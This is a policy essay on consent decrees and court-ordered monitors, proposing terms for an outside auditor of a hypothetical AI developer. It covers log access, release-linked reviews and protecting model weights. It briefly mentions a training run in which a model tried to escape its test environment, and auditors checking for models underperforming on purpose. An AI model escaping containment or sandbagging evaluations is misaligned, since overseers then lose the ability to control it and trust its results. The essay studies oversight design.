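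Federal oversight of the International Brotherhood of Teamsters lasted much longer than any of these monitorships. Prosecutors sued the union in 1988, alleging that the Mafia controlled it through bribery, embezzlement, violence and murder. The 1989 consent decree barred racketeering, let members elect their leaders directly and put the union under outside supervision. A 2015 agreement reduced the government's role but kept independent officers who could investigate and discipline members.

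In June 2026 the union and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked Judge Loretta Preska to end the monitorship. The timing could look like a political favour, because the union's president, Sean O'Brien, had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention and moved closer to Trump. But the monitor, Barbara Jones, who was best placed to judge the request, also supported it. Axios' *Teamsters, DOJ move to end federal monitorship after 37 years* (2026) quotes her finding that the union could now "adequately detect, investigate, and resolve instances of major corruption".

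Under the proposal, her position would end after three years unless she persuaded the court that the union still needed a monitor. The union would then have to keep an independent compliance professional permanently and give that person a seat on its board. LaborPress' *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union* reports that the court has since approved the change.

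### Whether a decree outlasts a change of government

Supporters of consent decrees often argue that a court order survives a change of government better than a contract with prosecutors does, and recent cases mostly support this.

| Case | Kind of oversight | The judge's role in ending or reducing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Agreement with prosecutors | He had to allow the dismissal unless prosecutors acted improperly | A consultant instead of the monitor planned in 2024 |
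| Stericycle | Deferred prosecution agreement | Very little | The monitor left early |
| Teamsters | Consent decree | She had to approve the change | Three more years with a monitor |
| New York ironworkers | Court-ordered supervision | He could refuse the joint proposal, and did | Supervision continues |
| Federal hiring | Consent decree | He had to approve the change | The decree ended |

The Teamsters decree lasted from George H. W. Bush's presidency into Trump's second term, and even then the government had to explain itself to a judge. The ironworkers' case is stronger evidence, because the judge overruled an agency that no longer wanted to pursue its own lawsuit.

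A guilty plea brings in a judge, but this protects a monitorship from ending early less than one might expect. Prosecutors ended monitorships early at Austal USA and at subsidiaries of Glencore and NatWest, even though all of them had pleaded guilty.

A change of administration can also stop a decree that a judge has not yet entered. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the city of Minneapolis agreed on a decree to reform the city's police, but no judge had entered it when the new administration asked to drop the case that May. The judge dismissed the case within days. An AI developer could avoid a decree by drawing out the final negotiations until after an election.

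A decree can also fail without anyone formally ending it. Judges normally wait for a party to report a violation, so a company may be able to ignore an order once the agency behind it loses interest. The risk is smaller when many states are parties, as in Meta's August 2026 settlement, because all of them would have to lose interest. FTC orders are less secure because the commission can set one aside without a judge, as it did for Rytr.

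These cases are few, and the longest-lasting decrees governed unions and public bodies rather than technology companies. They support the fairly narrow claim that a decree makes it slower and more public for a new government to abandon oversight. If the company and the government both want to end the decree, whether it survives will depend on the judge and the monitor's reports.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

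A change of owner can also end a company's promises. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, faced lawsuits from families who blamed it for teenagers' self-harm and suicides. In 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The restriction was voluntary, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with a plan to sell its business.

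Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restriction was incomplete and that a buyer could reverse it (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also worried about users' private conversations. The company held chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors.

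At the states' urging, the court ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed to review any sale. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department's watchdog for bankruptcy cases, chose the data-privacy expert Lucy Thompson. She must advise the court on privacy risks and possible protections before any sale goes through, but she cannot veto the sale or supervise the buyer afterwards.

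The first offer, for $10 million, came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was only one day old when Character.AI selected it. The company would not at first identify its backer, but the judge later made Character.AI name the backer as Octave Advisors, an investment firm. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed contract neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data. In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject those terms.

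Smirks and Pangs won the auction with an improved bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, which is a real concession to the states. It also describes the buyer as committed to Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

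A consent decree that bound future owners would have given the states a stronger legal position, although a buyer in bankruptcy might still have contested it. Without one, excluding minors' existing accounts from the sale would not by itself stop the new owner from letting teenagers open new accounts and chat freely in January. The judge could make the 2025 restriction a condition of the sale, and the buyer would then risk contempt by lifting it.

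## What an order for an AI developer would need to say

The developer in the earlier example promised hospitals an independent audit, blocked it, and settled a state attorney general's deception claim by accepting an outside auditor. The consent judgment required the developer to give the auditor complete training logs within ten working days of a request. To work for several years, the judgment would also have to specify which models it covers, who pays the auditor, when reviews happen and what the developer must do about a bad result. No court appears to have entered such an order against an AI developer, but the parties could copy most of the clauses from orders against other companies.

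### Four kinds of access

An auditor who can only send a model questions learns much less than one who can also examine its internals, read its training records and talk to the people who built it.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model behaves badly in the situations the auditor thinks to test | Abilities that appear only with cleverer prompting or extra training |
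| Weights and activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) | How easily extra training removes the safeguards, and signs that the model is underperforming on purpose | How the developer made the model, and whether it has a riskier one |
| Training records and compute logs | What the developer trained and when, and whether it ran the tests it reported | Anything the developer kept out of the logs |
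| Staff and documents | Whether people followed the rules, and who overruled a warning | Problems that nobody noticed or wrote down |

Compute logs can help an auditor find models that the developer has not mentioned. Suppose the developer has 100,000 AI chips, which could run for 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, but the logs account for only 205 million. If a large training run takes five million chip-hours, the unlogged 11 million would be enough for two. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but the auditor would have reason to ask the developer about it.

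In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with access to a model's weights can attack it more effectively, study how it works and retrain it, and that auditors also need information about how the developer built it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators could still only send queries at the end of 2025.

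Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the first level lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The second takes months and adds some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and interviews across the company. At the third, auditors stay for years and can examine anything. The fourth is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive them, for example through tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. They estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

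Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. But auditors at that level assume that the company is not deceiving them, which is hard to assume of a developer accused of deceiving its customers. The judgment should therefore add two requirements from the third level, authority to examine any system and a full account of the developer's computing power. In January 2026 they thought the complete third level might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon. The judge could consider after a year whether to require it.

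The levels are based on expert judgment, since nobody has compared what auditors find at each level. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if audits became common.

### Models and training runs

The judgment should cover every model that customers or the developer's own staff use, and every training run above a stated size, anywhere in the corporate group. ZTE's settlement with the Commerce Department covered affiliates worldwide, but Volkswagen's monitorship left out Porsche.

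An audit of the best-known product can easily miss a more dangerous version. Brundage and colleagues cite internal research models and versions adapted for a single customer, which may have different safeguards. The developer should also have to report runs it abandoned, because the original dispute was about a run in which the model tried to escape.

The order could cover any training run that uses more than a tenth of the computing power used to train the developer's largest released model, since a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. A smaller model can still be dangerous, for instance if it was trained on a larger model's answers, but the order would cover it as soon as anyone used it.

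Every month, the developer would send the auditor a list of covered models and runs. The 2020 Facebook order contains a similar duty to volunteer information. Such a duty would prevent the developer from waiting for the auditor to ask, as HSBC did with its monitor.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The attorney general and the developer would each propose three candidates for monitor. If they could not agree on one within 30 days, the judge would choose, so that the developer could not delay the appointment by repeatedly rejecting names. Meta's August 2026 settlement also gives both sides a say in the choice.

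The judge would set the auditor's fee before each year's work began, and the developer would deposit it with the court. This copies the central fund in the Gujarat pollution experiment and should prevent a dispute like Apple's over its monitor's hourly rate. Only the judge could dismiss the auditor, and only for misconduct or poor work.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend similar protections for bodies that oversee AI companies, including funding the company cannot withdraw. They belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts, so they know the problem well but have an interest in defending the Board's approach.

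The lead auditor should own no shares in the developer and should not work for it for two years afterwards, as in Justice Department monitorships. A stricter rule, such as a limit on how much of an audit firm's income comes from the developer, might be impractical. In other industries, auditors often consider their independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An audit firm charging this developer $3 million a year would need total annual fees of $20 million to $30 million to stay within those limits. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditing may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers.

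### What the auditor may inspect

The access clause would list:

- every covered model, including a version without its safeguards, with permission to test its internals and retrain a copy;
- complete training, testing and compute logs, including results the developer discarded;
- incident reports, risk assessments, release decisions and the messages about them;
- any employee or contractor, without a manager in the room.

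Meta's settlement already gives an auditor access to staff, systems and raw data. An order for an AI developer would also need to give the auditor access to a version of the model without safeguards, to test what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got around the safeguards.

The clause must let the auditor check employees' conduct as well as the company's policies, because the appeals court confined Apple's monitor to the compliance program. The developer could withhold only legally privileged material and would have to log each item it withheld. If its lawyers investigated an incident, the auditor would still get the facts and raw records.

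Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the developer refused to hand over the logs of a safety test, the auditor would report that it could not confirm the test had happened, and the developer could not advertise the test. Because the case began with a false claim to hospitals, the auditor should check all of the developer's public statements about its safety testing. The audit in Meta's settlement does not cover such statements.

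### Reviews tied to training and release

FTC orders typically require an assessment every two years. If the developer releases a model every four months, one assessment would cover six models, and many hospitals would have replaced the first long before the auditor reported. Guidehouse checked Meta's housing ads every four months, but even that schedule could miss the weeks before a release, when an audit is most useful.

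Brundage and colleagues suggest matching each review to how quickly its subject changes. Slow-moving matters such as management get a periodic review, events such as a release trigger their own, and software continuously watches for changes in how a released model is set up. For this developer, the judgment could require:

| Event | The developer's duty | The auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| A covered training run starts | Give notice within five working days | Does the logging work? |
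| Staff start using a new model | Give notice before they do | Has the developer tested its containment? |
| A release approaches | Hand over the final model and test results 15 working days ahead | Do the results hold up when the auditor repeats a sample? |
| A serious incident occurs | Give notice within 48 hours and preserve all records | What happened, according to the raw logs? |
| The developer changes a released model's safeguards | Give notice the same day | Do the earlier findings still apply? |
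| A year passes | Make staff and managers available | Do people follow the safety rules in practice? |

A finding would apply only to the version the auditor tested, and would lapse if the developer made important changes to it. The auditor would also compare the tested model with the one customers were using, since a developer could submit a cautious version and sell a different one.

After the 15 days, the developer could release the model even if the auditor was not satisfied, but it could not claim the model had passed. This rule would avoid the problem with the FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta, under which any serious gap in the privacy program could have stopped every new product. If the auditor found an immediate danger, the attorney general could ask the judge for an emergency order.

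### Protecting weights and secrets

The auditor would normally work on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers that the developer supplies, and would take away results but not model weights. A confidentiality agreement like the one Microsoft's Technical Committee signed would not be enough to protect the weights, because a thief could run the copied model immediately.

It would also help to divide the work so that no single person saw everything. One engineer could examine the weights while another read the security plans. Companies considering a merger already use a similar arrangement called a "clean team", a small group of people who can see secrets but take no part in commercial decisions.

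The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to answer them. The judgment should therefore bar the developer from watching the tests or keeping the questions without permission. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use. Until the software works on the largest models, the judgment would have to rely on separate computers and on penalties for looking at the other side's secrets.

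Security should not become a reason to black out documents the way privacy and privilege did at Volkswagen. If a record was too sensitive to copy, the auditor would read it on site.

### Who receives the findings

The auditor would send the full report to the attorney general and the developer's board on the same day, and file it with the court under seal. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of every change suggested by the developer or the attorney general's office. Promontory's settlement has a similar rule for changes suggested by clients.

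Within 30 days the developer would publish a summary, with a signed statement from the auditor that it was fair, a combination Brundage and colleagues also propose. The summary should name the models, describe the auditor's access and state whether the developer's claims to customers were true. The hospitals could then learn whether the promised audit had taken place, instead of waiting years for a court to release the report, as HSBC's critics have.

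### Serious findings and disputes

In Meta's settlement, much depends on whether a weakness is "material". The judgment against this developer should define in advance what counts as a serious finding, such as missing logs for a covered run, a reported test that nobody ran, or a model that escaped its test environment.

The developer would then have ten working days to send the attorney general a repair plan with dates. The attorney general would have to approve the plan, and the auditor would check the repairs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order against Dwolla required such an approved plan, whereas the 2020 Facebook order set no general deadline for repairs. The judgment could also set a daily payment for lateness, as American environmental decrees often do, so that the attorney general would not have to ask for a new fine each time.

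Disputes over access need a much faster procedure than the UAW's, which took about ten months, long enough for the developer in the example to release two more models. The order would give the developer three working days to object to a request, and a special master with technical training would decide within five more. Either side could then go to the judge. The parties cannot set the judge a deadline, so the developer would have to hand over the material while waiting for a ruling, unless the judge ordered otherwise. As in the UAW case, the auditor could read disputed documents but not share them.

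### When the order ends

The judgment would last five years, plus any time lost because the developer wrongly refused access. It would bind anyone who bought the business, a term that would have helped the states worried about Character.AI's sale. Only the judge could end it early, after hearing from the auditor, as happened with the Teamsters. Prosecutors could drop the monitors at Glencore and NatWest much more easily.

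Some of the order's technical terms would become obsolete within five years, so the parties should put the tests, log formats and size limits in an annex that the judge could update every year. The developer could then ask to replace an outdated test without reopening the whole judgment.

### Objections to such an order

The shortage of qualified auditors is probably the most serious practical problem. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and the people who know most about advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor, and training university researchers to join audit teams. One order would need only one team, so the shortage is a better argument against imposing 20 orders at once than against imposing the first.

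Auditors may also avoid the riskiest models if they fear that a rich developer will sue them over an unfavorable report. The judgment should bar the developer from suing over findings the auditor made in good faith.

More visitors mean more ways for secrets to leak. An audit firm that works for several developers would be an attractive target for spies, and might carry one client's ideas to another. Keeping the weights on site reduces this danger but cannot remove it. But the developer's own security may be poor, and an auditor who finds a badly protected server could make the weights safer overall. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

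Meta's executives argued in New Mexico that a monitor would delay safety work, and an audit could also take time from an AI developer's busy safety engineers. Fifty two-hour interviews a year would take only about 100 hours of staff time, but preparing logs could take far more, so the auditor should accept records in the form the developer already keeps. The hospitals would want to know if a developer needs months to find out what happened in its own training runs.

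Some uses of AI are classified, and a state attorney general has no right to see them. The judgment could exclude classified deployments but still cover the model's training before the armed forces received it. Auditors with security clearances could examine some of the excluded deployments if the federal government agreed. A federal official should have to confirm what is classified, because the developer would have a reason to exaggerate it.

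Most disputes would not require the judge to know how AI models are trained. Whether the developer delivered a log on time, for example, is an ordinary question of fact. The special master could handle technical questions, and the annex would already specify which tests count. The judge would not have to decide whether a model was safe in general, which would be close to applying the kind of vague standard that Judge Biedscheid refused to adopt for Meta.

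### Florida's proposal for court-ordered monitors

A state could also pass a law that lets judges impose a monitor. In September 2026 James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, the penalties include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitorship and suspension of business in the state. The law would apply to companies that own, control or distribute the product, especially those with "practical control" over its design, training and safety settings.

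The idea grew out of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT and opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which the Florida Attorney General's Office announced in April 2026 (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Uthmeier said in a statement that "a chatbot cannot be charged", but he argued that the corporation behind it can be (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026).

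Nobody had drafted a bill when Uthmeier spoke, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Legislators cannot consider one until March unless someone calls a special session.

A convicted company could be given a monitor without its consent, which is an advantage over a settlement. But prosecutors would first have to prove a crime, and it is unclear what a chatbot would have to do to "participate" in one or how much the company's executives would have to know. Uthmeier asked how aware the executives were of the chatbot's behaviour. The monitor might also concentrate on what the chatbot tells its users and never look at the company's unreleased models, so the bill would need an access clause as detailed as the one in the example.

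A legislature that mainly wanted audits could require them without waiting for a company to commit a crime. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting by making an audit a condition of government purchases of AI for sensitive areas such as health and defence. A company that sold nothing to the government could still avoid the audit.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies in the September 2026 accord have until the end of the year to hire their auditors. Under the accord's terms alone, those auditors would fall well short of the example because they would have no guaranteed access to records and no judge to settle disputes.

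Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But a hospital deciding whether to buy a model has no right to see the auditors' results.

A company could fix much of this in the auditor's contract. It could pay a year's fee in advance, promise all four kinds of access, tie reviews to its releases and let the auditor publish a summary. It could also agree to arbitrate disputes. The contract would still be weaker than a judgment, because the company and the auditor could agree to change it or let it expire.

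However, if a company published those terms and advertised them to customers, breaking them could expose it to the same kind of deception claim as the developer in the example. The FTC, the federal agency best placed to bring that claim, already knows about the deadline. Stan reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the 3 December meeting where the companies agreed to it.
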